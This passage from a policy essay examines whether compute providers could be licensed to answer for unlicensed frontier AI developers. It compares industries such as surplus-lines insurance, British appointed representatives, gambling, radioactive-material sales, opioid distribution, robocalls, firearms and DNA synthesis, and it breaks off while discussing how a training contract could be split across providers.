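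These substitutes are weaker than a provider that can refuse, but they apply to companies that the authority can easily identify. Google and Meta can't deny that they train large models, and they have a lot to lose. Their most likely offence is to start a run before it is approved or let it grow beyond its licence, and inspectors with access to the logs have a fair chance of detecting that. An unknown start-up is more likely to avoid the authority altogether, but it can seldom afford its own machines. At roughly $30,000 each, 30,000 H100s would cost $900 million, before the building and electricity. Renting them for 100 days would cost $144 million, but the start-up would then have to deal with a provider.

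## Industries in which a licensed intermediary answers for an unlicensed originator

A different law could license only the provider that rents 30,000 chips to the start-up, and make the provider answer for what the start-up does. Some older industries work roughly this way. An unlicensed company does business through a licensed one, which must check the unlicensed company and sometimes pay for its mistakes.

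### Surplus-lines insurance

An American insurer normally needs a licence in every state where it sells policies. Suppose no licensed insurer in a state will cover a company that stages drone displays, because the business is too new to have figures on past losses. The company can go to a surplus-lines broker, who holds a state licence to place unusual risks with insurers that the state has not licensed. *Surplus Lines*, from the state insurance regulators' association (NAIC), puts surplus-lines premiums at $131 billion in 2024, about 12% of the American market for property and casualty insurance.

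The association also publishes a template for state laws, NAIC's *Nonadmitted Insurance Model Act* (2023). Under it, the broker has four main tasks:

1. The broker first looks for cover from insurers that the state has licensed. According to WSIA's *What is Surplus Lines*, a trade association's guide, three of them must usually decline. Large companies that employ or hire a risk manager can skip this step.
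2. The broker checks that the unlicensed insurer may write this type of policy in its home state and has enough capital, normally at least $15 million. A foreign insurer must instead appear on a list that the association keeps.
3. The broker gives the customer a notice, in large type, that the state's guaranty fund will not pay if the insurer fails. Licensed insurers finance this fund to cover each other's unpaid claims.
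4. The broker reports the policy to the state and pays the tax on it.

The model act makes the broker liable for an insurer's unpaid claim only if the claim goes unpaid because the broker failed to make the required checks. Suppose the insurer collapses while it owes the drone company $2 million. If the broker followed the rules, the drone company bears whatever loss it can't recover from the failed insurer. If the broker never checked the insurer's capital, and the claim goes unpaid for that reason, the broker owes the full $2 million.

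Regulators did not always accept this arrangement. New York passed the first surplus-lines law in 1890, but five years later a committee of the regulators' association, worried about what it called "underground insurance", recommended that states ban insurers from selling without a licence. In 1905 the association instead published guidelines for regulating the trade. Some rules have since been loosened. Several states no longer require the search among licensed insurers, and a federal law of 2010, U.S. Code's *Uniform standards for surplus lines eligibility* (2011), stops states from setting their own eligibility tests or barring brokers from using foreign insurers on the association's list.

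NAIC says surplus-lines insurers have historically had a low insolvency rate, and it credits state supervision of insurers' finances. Its members do that supervising, so they aren't neutral judges, but legislators would hardly have relaxed the rules if brokers had regularly left customers with worthless policies.

The low insolvency rate is probably due more to the insurers' home regulators than to the brokers. A surplus-lines insurer lacks a licence only in the customer's state. An authority elsewhere has licensed it and monitors its finances, and the broker merely confirms this. Some states make the broker's task even easier by publishing a list of approved insurers. Insurance Journal's *NRRA Surplus Lines Requirements* (2011) argues that such a list greatly reduces, and may remove, the broker's duty to investigate an insurer's finances.

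A compute provider in the broker's position would have no similar records to check. The start-up has no licence from another government to train models, and no single figure indicates a model's safety the way $15 million in capital indicates an insurer's ability to pay. If a government created a list of approved developers for providers to check, it would in effect be licensing the developers.

### Appointed representatives in British finance

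In Britain, a firm normally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to sell financial products or advise on them. Since 1986, however, an authorised firm, called the principal, has been able to appoint representatives that do this work under its responsibility. A representative can be a veterinary practice that arranges pet insurance or a financial adviser who belongs to a national network.

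HM Treasury's *The Appointed Representatives Regime* (2026) counts about 34,000 representatives and 2,400 principals. The law treats whatever a representative does in the agreed business as if the principal had expressly permitted it, so a customer who gets bad pension advice from a representative can claim against the principal. The principal has a much heavier responsibility than the surplus-lines broker, since it can be liable even if it made every check. In return, it has a lot of control over the representative, because it must establish that the representative is solvent, competent and of good character, and then supervise its work.

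The FCA's *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime through greater use of data* (2023) explains that appointed representatives mostly distribute products and give advice. They generally cannot manage investments or issue insurance policies, so the riskiest work stays with authorised firms.

Even so, the regulator found in *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime* (FCA, 2021) that principals generated 50% to 400% more complaints and supervisory cases than other authorised firms. Principals and their representatives also accounted for 61% of the value of claims between 2018 and mid-2019 on the industry's compensation scheme, which pays customers when a firm cannot. That was about £670 million out of £1.1 billion.

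The FCA blamed principals that made too few checks before an appointment and supervised too little afterwards. One principal took on a company soon after one of the company's directors went to prison for fraud. In a 2021 survey, 38% of principals checked for criminal records only at the time of appointment.

These figures don't prove that the arrangement causes misconduct. Firms that doubt they could get their own authorisation may choose to become representatives, which would raise the number of complaints even if their principals were careful. But the law relies on principals to screen out such firms, so the excess complaints count against the arrangement under either explanation.

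Some representatives also got around the limits on their role by lending staff to the principal, where they could manage investments, and then advertising themselves as investment managers. The collapse of the finance company Greensill Capital in 2021, which directly cost investors an estimated £1 billion, exposed another weakness. One of Greensill's subsidiaries was a representative of an authorised firm, Mirabella Advisers, but Mirabella had accepted responsibility only for the subsidiary's regulated business, and much of the group's activity was outside the FCA's remit.

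A compute provider would face both problems. If it accepted responsibility for a customer that said it would only run finished models, the customer might start training a model. If the provider answered only for work on its own machines, nobody would answer for what the developer later did with the weights elsewhere.

### What better supervision achieved

The FCA tightened its rules in December 2022. According to REG's *Principal Firms Time to Act* (2022), a principal must notify the regulator 30 days before appointing a representative, review each one every year, and report each one's revenue and complaints. Before this, principals reported complaints as a single total, which made it hard for the regulator to identify a bad representative. Between July 2022 and August 2023, principals dropped more than 1,300 representatives after the FCA questioned their arrangements.

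The table gives the number of complaints that firms received for every £1 million of revenue from regulated business, according to FCA data.

| Type of firm | 2021, without representatives | 2021, principals | 2024, without representatives | 2024, principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General insurance brokers | 56.1 | 118.2 | 68.0 | 55.2 |
| Mortgage brokers | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Financial advisers | 2.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 7.9 |

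Principals in insurance and mortgages now do slightly better than other firms. Among financial advisers the gap has widened, and principals receive more than five times as many complaints as other firms. The FCA thinks complaints about ongoing advice services are a likely cause. It also notes that larger principals produced most of the improvement in insurance and mortgages, while smaller ones still attract more complaints than comparable firms. The figures for the smallest insurance principals vary too much from year to year to show a clear trend.

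The number of supervisory cases is harder to interpret because it depends on the FCA's own effort as well as firms' misconduct. The FCA opened 1,115 cases in 2020, 3,182 in 2021 and 1,933 in 2024, and it wanted more in the short term because it was looking harder for problems. In its survey for 2024/25, 60% of principals said oversight had improved, but they were partly assessing their own work.

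Supervision seems to have helped where principals were large and the regulator had good data. But most principals are small. About half have only one representative, and a small principal may depend on that representative for much of its income, which would make the representative hard to discipline. Compute providers also vary widely in size, and a small data-centre company with one large AI customer would find that customer just as hard to discipline.

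### Permission to vouch for others

In Britain, a company without authorisation generally needs an authorised firm's approval to advertise an investment to the public. Until 2024, an authorised firm could give this approval to almost any unauthorised company. The firm must check that the advertisement is fair, clear and not misleading. It vouches only for the advertisement, so the investor bears the loss if the investment fails without any dishonesty.

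The weakness was that a firm could approve an advertisement without understanding the product. A firm that knew only about car insurance could approve an advertisement for property bonds. Parliament changed the law in 2023, and since February 2024 a firm has generally needed specific permission from the FCA to approve other companies' advertisements. The FCA can refuse if the firm lacks the necessary expertise.

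HM Treasury now proposes the same step for representatives. Any authorised firm can still become a principal without further approval, even if it has no staff who could supervise another business. Under the proposal, a firm would need the FCA's permission, which the FCA could restrict or withdraw without closing the rest of the firm. Existing principals would get the permission automatically, so the FCA would still have to find the weak ones among them.

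The proposal would also let the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes without a court, order a representative to pay a customer when the principal is not responsible. At present the ombudsman has to reject such complaints, which can arise when a representative acts outside the agreed business. The Treasury says these cases are rare but admits that many representatives might be too small to pay a large award. The FCA's general conduct rules would also apply directly to representatives' staff. The consultation closed in April 2026, and Buzzacott's *HM Treasury consultation launched as Appointed Representatives regime is under review* (2026) reported that month that the Treasury was considering the responses.

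Britain has had this system for 40 years and has gradually moved away from relying on the principal alone. The regulator now collects data on each representative. Under the proposals, it would also decide who may be a principal, and the ombudsman could deal with representatives directly. A law that made compute providers answer for AI developers would probably need similar additions. The authority would have to test separately whether a provider could judge a model, and few would pass today.

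### White-label gambling

A company needs a licence from the Gambling Commission to offer online gambling to people in Great Britain. In a white-label partnership, a licence holder runs a gambling site under the name of another business, which may have no British licence. The licence holder is legally the operator, so it owes customers their money and must follow the rules on problem gambling and money laundering.

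TGP Europe, a company based on the Isle of Man, specialised in letting other betting brands operate under its licence. Its partners included brands aimed mainly at customers in Asia, several of which sponsored English football clubs. According to CMS's *TGP fined for AML and social responsibility failures* (2023), 19 websites and sports-betting brands operated under TGP's licence. In April 2023 the Gambling Commission fined TGP £316,250, gave it an official warning and added conditions to its licence. TGP's failures included weak checks on partners before signing agreements with them.

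TGP did not improve enough, and in May 2025 the regulator told it to pay £3.3 million, about ten times the earlier fine, and to make major changes if it wanted to keep trading. According to the Gambling Commission's *TGP Europe leaves GB market following Commission investigation* (2025), TGP had not properly checked every company involved in a partner's ownership, where the money for its deals came from, or whether a partner was breaking the law in other countries. TGP surrendered its licence instead of making the changes. SBC News' *TGP Europe exits UK* (2025) reported that all 15 of its websites had stopped accepting customers, and that TGP had held no licence on the Isle of Man for five years.

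TGP failed to make ordinary know-your-customer checks, which a compute provider could also carry out. An intermediary can therefore fail at even the easiest part of the job when the businesses it has to check also pay it. Another possible explanation is that the first fine was too small.

The closure left Bournemouth, Fulham, Newcastle, Wolverhampton and Burnley with sponsors that had no British licence. The Commission warned the clubs that their officers could go to prison for promoting an unlicensed business that dealt with British customers, and said it would spot-check whether the sites stayed blocked. But a brand that blocks British customers needs no British licence. CMS's *From Stake to TGP* says Everton kept the betting company Stake as its sponsor on that basis.

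The Commission penalised TGP and warned other licence holders, but did not start licensing the brands themselves. That was enough to protect British gamblers, provided the blocks worked, because a gambling site harms people mainly where they can use it. The brands could keep operating in Asia. An AI developer whose provider lost its licence could likewise move its weights to machines abroad, but a dangerous model trained there could still harm people in the country that had withdrawn the licence.

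### Synapse and its partner banks

In the United States, only a bank can offer insured deposits, but many people open accounts through apps from financial-technology companies that have no banking licence. A partner bank holds the money. Regulators expect the bank to vet and monitor its partners, and in 2023 they reminded banks that using another company does not reduce their responsibility.

Synapse connected fintech apps to banks. From 2014 it opened bank accounts for about 100 fintechs and their customers, according to a court report published by Cravath (2024), the law firm of the trustee who took over Synapse after it went bankrupt. Synapse also kept the ledger that recorded how much belonged to each customer. Suppose an app had 1,000 customers with $1,000 each, and Synapse had spread the money over two banks. If one bank held $500,000 and the other held $300,000, then $200,000 would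 be missing, but neither bank could tell from its own balance.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. A rescue deal fell through, and the company dismissed its last employees on 24 May. Banking Dive reported that more than 100,000 customers could not get into their accounts while the companies argued over the balances. The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the agency that insures bank deposits, as trustee. In her first report, she estimated that $85 million was missing. Fintech Nexus' *Jelena McWilliams finds $85 million missing in Synapse fiasco* (2024) adds that Synapse had apparently mixed funds between several banks, and that nobody was left at the company to explain its records.

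By January 2025 the banks had returned over $192 million of the $219 million that they had reportedly held for customers, according to a later report from the trustee (Cravath (2025)). Apart from the money not yet returned, the ledger recorded $65 million to $95 million more than the banks held, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*. The trustee concluded that this shortfall existed before the bankruptcy, but she lacked the money to find out exactly how it arose.

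Customers bore much of the loss. Reynolds Center's *The human cost of Synapse's collapse* includes interviews with savers who had believed that federal deposit insurance protected them, including a woman with more than $11,000 in an account at the app Yotta. That insurance pays when a bank fails, and no partner bank had failed. Each bank could argue that it had returned the money it held, so customers had no simple claim against the banks, even though the banks were licensed.

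In September 2024 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed requiring banks to keep records of who owns the money in such shared accounts and to reconcile them every day. A bank could hire another company to do the work, but the bank would need continuous access to the records.

A compute provider is better placed than Synapse's banks in one respect, because its own equipment records which chips were used and for how long. But if a start-up developer went bankrupt and dismissed its staff, a provider that had relied on the developer's summaries of its safety tests might be unable to find out what the model could do or who had copies of it. A licence could guard against this by requiring the developer to deposit its test records with an independent custodian.

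### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The last row of the table describes a law that licensed the compute provider and made it answer for an unlicensed frontier developer.

| Industry | Licensed party | What it can check | What the unlicensed party does | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus-lines insurance | Broker | The insurer's home licence and capital | Insures risks that licensed insurers usually decline | The policyholder, unless the broker's breach caused the loss |
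| Appointed representatives | Principal | The representative's staff, finances and work | Mostly sells and advises | The principal, within the agreed business; sometimes the compensation scheme |
| Approved advertisements | Approver | The advertisement and the evidence for it | Offers the investment | The investor, if the investment honestly fails |
| White-label gambling | Site operator | The brand's owners, money and conduct abroad | Supplies the brand | The operator owes customers their balances; other people suffer from money laundering |
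| Fintech accounts | Bank | The ledger, if the bank has access to it | Runs the app and often keeps the records | At Synapse, largely the customers |
| Frontier AI | Compute provider | The customer's identity, chips and hours; little about the model | Designs, trains and tests the model | Potentially anyone |

These arrangements work best when a loss is small enough for somebody to pay. Insurance policies have a maximum payout. British principals must hold insurance for their representatives' work where the rules require it, but the FCA found that some policies left representatives out. Customers are protected from a small loss only if somebody has a duty to pay it. The Synapse shortfall averaged less than $1,000 per locked-out customer, and the banks could probably have covered it if the law had clearly made them responsible.

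Some harm from AI is also small enough to insure. If a company's chatbot leaks customer records, an insurer can estimate the cost and sell a policy. Even new kinds of risk can be insured, since surplus-lines insurers specialise in risks without a loss history. But if a model helped someone start a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, a provider with $40 billion in assets could pay at most 4% of the damage. An insurer would cap its payout far below the total, and money would not undo the harm.

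A computing provider can only partly inspect an AI start-up. It can check the start-up's owners as well as TGP should have checked its partners, and it can measure the machines better than Synapse's banks could follow their customers' money. But it cannot supervise training as a good principal supervises an adviser, because it normally sees neither the code nor the test results.

Frontier AI developers also don't meet the condition that the unlicensed party have a limited role. In Britain, a licensed firm's representative may sell an insurance policy but not issue one, whereas an AI start-up designs the model, trains it and decides who gets it.

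All three conditions are more likely to hold for a company that builds a narrow product on another company's model. Suppose a licensed developer lets a small firm use its model to answer questions about train tickets. The developer already knows what the model can do. It can restrict the firm to that task, cut off access within minutes and, if their contract allows, monitor the firm's use. The likely losses are wrong refunds and leaked addresses. The small firm could reasonably work under the developer's licence, much as a vet sells pet insurance under a principal's licence. The developer would make a better principal than the company that owns the chips.

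## Industries in which suppliers may deal only with licence holders

American law already bars sellers of radioactive material, medicine wholesalers and telephone companies from dealing with anyone who lacks a required status, such as a licence or a place on a list. A compute provider that had to turn away unlicensed developers would be under the same kind of rule. Gun dealers and companies that make DNA have related duties, though most of their customers need no licence. Several of these systems for checking customers have failed badly.

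### Radioactive material

Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, and builders use gauges that contain small amounts of it to measure moisture. Terrorists could spread the material with explosives in a "dirty bomb". An American company generally needs a licence to possess radioactive material, except in very small quantities such as those in smoke detectors. The licence comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the 40 states that have taken over this work. There are about 20,000 licence holders under the states and 2,700 NRC licences (NRC, 2026).

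International guidelines sort quantities of radioactive material into five categories. Category 3 starts at an amount that is enough to injure someone permanently. Category 2 starts at ten times that amount, and category 1 at a thousand times that amount.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has repeatedly tested this system with fake companies. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, told a Senate subcommittee that a company existing only on paper had obtained a genuine NRC licence in about four weeks, without a visit from anyone. The licence covered up to five portable gauges, according to KPBS (2007). The investigators altered it to remove the limit, and two suppliers then agreed to ship enough gauges to reach category 3. The investigators bought none. One supplier's representative said his company did not check licences with the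 NRC and looked only at the faxed front page and whether the order exceeded the limit printed there.

The investigators also applied in a state where officials visit every new applicant, and withdrew their application when the examiner said she would visit. That state would have stopped the fake company before any seller had to spot a forgery. The NRC suspended its own licensing while it decided what to change, then gave its examiners criteria for when to visit or meet an applicant.

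In a 2016 test, a fake company with a licence for one category 3 quantity ordered that amount from one seller, then used an altered copy of the licence to order the same amount from another. Both sellers were ready to deliver. *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* acknowledges that the two orders together would have made a category 2 quantity. The national tracking system covers only categories 1 and 2, so it would not have shown either seller the other's order.

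GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that in the next test, investigators did buy category 3 material from two American sellers, using a forged licence. Both sellers shipped the material, but the investigators refused the deliveries, so it went back.

### When the seller has to ask the regulator

GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 material, because sellers of that material may not rely on a copy of the customer's licence, as sellers of category 3 material can. Under NRC's *Additional requirements for transfer of category 1 and category 2 quantities* (2013), they must confirm with the regulator, or through its online system, that the licence covers the type, form and quantity ordered. If the system is down and the seller cannot reach the regulator, it may accept the customer's written certification in an emergency, but it must confirm this by the end of the next business day.

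GAO never tested the stricter check, so its investigation does not show how often that check would catch a forgery. In one encouraging case from the investigation, however, a foreign seller contacted the state regulator about a category 3 order, although no American rule required it to and it stood to lose the sale. The regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI.

The stricter rule exempts transfers within the same organisation. This makes sense for a hospital that moves material between buildings, but the same exemption in an AI law would let Google supply computing power to its own researchers without a check.

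In December 2022, NRC staff proposed extending the check to category 3. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) shows that the four commissioners split two to two, so the proposal failed. The NRC announced in the Federal Register (2024) that it was dropping the rule.

The opponents thought the rule would cost too much for no proven benefit. Caputo (2024), in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112*, said it would have a net cost of $23.1 million and affect more than 4,000 licence holders. She found only one reported event involving a category 3 source since January 2017. Wright (2024), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, cited the staff's own view that the existing rules gave adequate protection.

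The disagreement is partly about which costs to count. The NRC considers prompt deaths and immediate injuries from radiation, while GAO also considers evacuation and clean-up. In 2019 an accident at the University of Washington cost $156 million, although it involved less than a category 3 quantity of radioactive material. A licence check would not have prevented that accident, but it shows how expensive a small release can be. If a dirty bomb cost the same, a $23.1 million rule would break even with a 15% chance of preventing one. GAO expects a bomb made with a category 3 quantity to cost billions, and at $2 billion the break-even chance is about 1%. Opponents could reply that nobody knows whether the rule has even a 1% chance of preventing a bomb.

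By March 2026 the NRC had taken no further action on the check, according to GAO, and had postponed work on features such as QR codes that would make licences harder to forge. In May it proposed letting users of portable gauges register, pay a fee and certify that they understand the rules, instead of applying for an individual licence. The fake company of 2007 had arranged to buy portable gauges. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), another proposal, would relax several security duties but does not list the sellers' licence check among its changes.

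### Controlled medicines

Every company that makes, distributes or dispenses opioid painkillers in the United States, and every doctor who prescribes them, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). This registration is a licence, because the DEA must approve it first and can withdraw it. Wholesalers may supply only registered customers. Since 1971 they have had to run a system for spotting suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones, and report them to the DEA.

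Wholesalers mostly sold to registered pharmacies, but in enormous quantities. In 2019 the Washington Post analysed DEA sales records it had obtained through a court case and found that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012. Annual shipments rose over that period from 8.4 billion pills to 12.6 billion, or about 40 for every person in the country.

Some local figures should have alarmed anyone who saw them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee reported in 2018 that distributors had sent 20.8 million opioid pills over 11 years to Williamson, West Virginia, a town of about 3,000 people. That is roughly 630 pills a year per resident, although the pharmacies also drew customers from elsewhere. The committee found that in 2007 the wholesaler McKesson sent one pharmacy in nearby Kermit an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, when the threshold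 in McKesson's own monitoring programme was 8,000 a month.

Registration did not prevent this because it established who could buy opioids but not how many they could reasonably need. The DEA had registered the whole supply chain, including the doctors who wrote the prescriptions and the pharmacies that filled them. The DEA also sets an annual limit on how much of each drug manufacturers may produce, and the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the DEA had raised the limit for oxycodone by more than 400% between 2002 and 2013.

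Wholesalers also did not know how much a pharmacy was buying from their competitors. The DEA knew, because manufacturers and distributors reported their sales to it, but it did not share useful totals with them. Its records of suspicious orders were scattered because companies sent most reports to local offices. The inspector general found that the central database held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. In 2018 the DEA began letting wholesalers see how many other suppliers a customer had used recently, and Congress passed a law that year requiring it to share quantities as well.

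Wholesalers also had a financial reason to overlook suspicious orders. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the DEA's decision to revoke Masters Pharmaceutical's registration. The company's computer system had flagged unusual orders, but employees often reduced or deleted them without telling the DEA, or filled them without a proper investigation. The court confirmed that a distributor must refuse a suspicious order or investigate it and resolve the suspicion before shipping.

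Fines had not changed the larger companies' conduct enough. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 for failing to report suspicious orders, and $150 million in 2017 for similar failures. The second payment was less than 0.1% of its annual revenue of about $198 billion, though wholesalers keep only a small part of revenue as profit.

In 2022 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen finalised a settlement with states and local governments worth up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. They also had to set up an independent clearinghouse that combines data on all three companies' shipments, so that one company's staff can see when a pharmacy is buying heavily from the others. By then, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, nearly 280,000 people had died from overdoses involving prescription opioids since 1999.

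The distributors argue that they were the wrong party to blame. A federal judge agreed in 2022, in a case brought by the city of Huntington and its county in West Virginia. He found that the companies had shipped to licensed pharmacies and that doctors acting in good faith had driven demand. An appeals court overturned his decision in October 2025. If a licensed developer trained a dangerous model, its compute provider could make the same defence with more force, because a provider sees much less of a model than a wholesaler sees of an order for pills.

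### Robocalls

Automated calls with a recorded message, known as robocalls, often pass through several telephone companies before they reach the person who answers. Each company must describe in the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) Robocall Mitigation Database how it prevents illegal calls, and certify that it authenticates caller ID wherever its network supports this. *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) explains that telephone companies may accept traffic only from companies in the database, so removal effectively disconnects a company from the American network.

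The database opened in 2021. It is a registration scheme, because a provider can file without the FCC's prior approval. But a provider that has been removed can return only if two FCC bureaus agree, so the scheme becomes a licensing one for those providers.

In December 2024 the FCC told 2,411 providers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay. It removed 185 on 6 August 2025 and more than 1,200 on 25 August (FCC, 2025). TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025) calculates that the two rounds removed about 13.7% of the certifications on file. Other telephone companies had two business days to stop accepting traffic directly from the providers removed on 25 August.

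The FCC removed far fewer companies in 2026. In March it ordered 35 to correct their filings or explain themselves, and 14 of them had done neither and been removed by September (FCC, 2026). It removed eight more in November for ignoring requests to help trace suspicious calls. Keith (2026) reports more than 1,400 removals since January 2025, so the two rounds of August 2025 account for nearly all of them.

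Removal is quick once the FCC orders it, but the order can take a long time. Investigators traced illegal calls to a company called Belthrough in 2024 and 2025. The FCC warned it in September 2025 and removed it in March 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Suspends Belthrough from Phone Network for Violating Robocall Rules* (2026) reports. Belthrough could have carried calls for six months after the warning. An authority that took six months to remove a developer from its register would usually act after a 100-day training run had finished.

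The large removals were also mostly about paperwork. The first 185 companies had all appeared in at least one investigation of suspicious calls, as the source, the company that brought the calls into the country or a provider that did not respond. But the legal ground for removing the larger group was deficient filings, not the calls they carried, according to Mondaq's *FCC First National Security Cited for Removal from Robocall Mitigation Database*. A dishonest company can therefore stay in the database for some time by filing a convincing plan. Mondaq's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes an Additional 1,203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers* (2025) says that the FCC also apparently removed some honest companies by mistake.

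No published study appears to have measured how the removals affected illegal calls. US PIRG, a consumer group, used data from the call-blocking company YouMail to estimate that Americans received about 2.6 billion scam and telemarketing robocalls a month in the first nine months of 2025, up from about 2.1 billion in 2024. Most of that period came before the August removals, so the figures provide little evidence of their effect, but they show that the calls were still increasing four years after the database opened.

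The FCC has since tried to make the database more reliable. According to National Law Review's *Annual Robocall Mitigation Database Recertifications Deadline Upcoming* (2026), providers must now recertify every year, update their details within ten business days of a change and use a more secure login. They also face higher penalties for false information. Consumers, state officials and other providers will get a dedicated way to report deficient filings, according to Mondaq's *Important "Robocall" Regulatory Updates* (2026). These changes help remove out-of-date entries, but the FCC still does not examine new providers before they start carrying calls.

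### Firearms

US federal law requires companies that make or deal in firearms to have a licence. A private buyer needs no federal licence, but a licensed dealer must run a background check before the sale. A dealer selling to another dealer must confirm that the buyer is licensed, and can look up the licence on a website run by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF).

Background checks on gun buyers show why the law has to specify what happens when the authority does not answer. If the FBI has not finished a check within three business days, the dealer can generally complete the sale. In 2015 a man bought a pistol this way and killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The FBI's director said afterwards that a complete check would have stopped the sale. If the authority has not answered about a training run, the provider should wait, but the authority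 would need a strict deadline.

Kits for assembling guns at home created a bigger gap. For years, companies sold kits with an unfinished frame or receiver, the part of a gun that holds the firing mechanism. The ATF had treated many of these kits as parts, not firearms, so a company could sell them without a licence, a serial number or a background check. People called the assembled guns "ghost guns" because the police could rarely trace them.

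Police asked the ATF to trace about 1,600 ghost guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The government said attempts to trace them had been "almost entirely futile". In 2022 the ATF issued a rule that treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun. Kit makers and sellers challenged the rule, and the Court upheld it seven to two. The case concerned whether the rule was invalid in every application, so the Court did not decide the status of every kit on the market.

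The rule did not immediately reduce the number of ghost guns in circulation. According to the ATF, police recovered about 27,500 suspected ghost guns in 2023. Many were probably older guns, and police may have become better at recognising them, so the number does not prove that the rule failed.

A developer that builds its own cluster resembles someone who buys a gun kit. If a law licensed only companies that rent out finished clusters, the developer could buy the chips, servers and cables and assemble them without dealing with a licensed provider. The ATF moved the duty to the company that sells the parts. An AI law could similarly require chip sellers to check the licence of anyone who buys enough for a frontier training run. It would have to define "enough" to cover purchases split across several deliveries, just as the ATF had to define when a box of parts counts as a gun.

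This approach should work better for chips than for guns. Federal law generally lets people make a gun for their own use without a licence, and someone with a 3D printer can make the regulated part at home, but nobody can make an H100 chip that way. A check on sales would still not reach a company that already owns the chips it needs.

### DNA synthesis

Biologists order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, usually for harmless purposes such as developing medicines. But someone could order genetic material from a virus that causes serious disease, so many suppliers compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The customer doesn't need a licence to place an order, so the supplier has to judge for itself whether the customer has a good reason.

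Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested these checks, with the FBI's approval, by placing divided orders for genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus. They reported in 2024 that 36 of the 38 companies they approached had filled the orders. This was a single test with one virus, but a 95% failure rate is too high to blame on a few careless companies.

Suppliers work alone, so they cannot easily tell what a customer has ordered elsewhere. They also compete on price and speed, so a supplier that questions its customers carefully may lose them to one that doesn't.

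In the United States, screening has been largely voluntary. The government published guidance in 2010, and in 2024 the Biden administration adopted a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen. The framework would not have covered privately funded customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision by August, but the deadline passed without a new version, and no general federal duty to screen appears to have been in force in 2026.

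The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also proposed a way for suppliers to share data about potentially malicious customers. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory for suppliers. None of these measures would require customers to hold a licence. Suppliers would still have to decide for themselves whether each unfamiliar customer was legitimate, whereas a seller of radioactive material can ask a regulator that has already made that decision.

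### What separates the checks that worked

| Trade | Must the supplier check with an official source? | Can anyone see purchases from several suppliers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive material, categories 1 and 2 | Yes | The regulators, through a tracking system | GAO did not try to get past the check |
| Radioactive material, category 3 | No, a copy of the licence is enough | Nobody routinely | Two sellers accepted a forged licence |
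| Opioid painkillers | It must confirm the customer's registration | The DEA, but wholesalers saw little before 2018 | Registered companies supplied far too many pills |
| Telephone calls | Yes, it must use the FCC's database | Investigators can trace calls afterwards | Over 1,400 removals; effect on calls unknown |
| Firearms | Yes, when a licensed dealer sells | No single dealer can | Kits escaped the check until 2022 |
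| DNA synthesis | There is no licence to check | Nobody routinely | 36 of 38 companies filled the test orders |

Live verification, in which the supplier checks with the authority at the time of the sale, is the best protection against forged and altered licences. The 2022 forgery deceived two sellers who relied on a copy, but another forged licence failed as soon as a seller contacted the regulator. Live verification would also place little burden on a compute provider, which would check only a few large contracts a year, whereas the rejected NRC rule would have affected thousands of licence holders.

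A live check only confirms what is in the register, though. The fake company of 2007 had a genuine NRC licence, the pharmacies in West Virginia were registered, and the FCC's database contained more than a thousand deficient filings. An AI authority therefore has to examine developers properly before it adds them to the register. A visit to the applicant's office would be a good start.

The register also has to combine orders from different suppliers. Suppose a developer has a licence for 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and signs contracts with two providers, each for 10²⁶. Each provider would find a valid licence that covers its own contract. If the register deducted the first contract from the allowance, it would show the second provider that only 0.5 × 10²⁶ remained. NRC officials have called a fully automated check of this kind impractical for radioactive material, because licences are complex and the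 system would need data on how much each company already holds. Computing power is simpler to add up, since the register could express every contract in FLOP.

Pooled data helps only if somebody acts on it. The DEA had figures for every wholesaler's sales while shipments were rising, and still approved higher production. The law could require the authority to investigate within a fixed number of days when a developer's contracts exceed what its licence allows, and let providers refuse further orders in the meantime.

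Penalties for suppliers matter most when the customer is valuable. The foreign seller that exposed the forged licence gave up a sale without any legal duty to do so, but a regulator cannot count on other suppliers doing the same. McKesson kept failing to report suspicious orders after its first fine, and the much larger settlement came only after years of litigation. The settlement's effect on the company's behaviour is hard to judge because, by then, the DEA had tightened its limits and doctors had become more cautious.

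The threat of losing a separate permission to host frontier training runs may deter compute providers more than a fine would. The FCC can cut off a small telephone company within two days because callers can use another one. An authority could do the same to a small data-centre company, but not to one as large as Microsoft.

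## Splitting, resale and smaller training runs

A provider checks a developer's licence only when the order is large enough, so a lot depends on how the law measures an order. Suppose each compute provider must check any customer whose contract allows a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The start-up still needs 30,000 H100s for 100 days, but it rents 10,000 from each of three providers. Each one supplies a third of the run:

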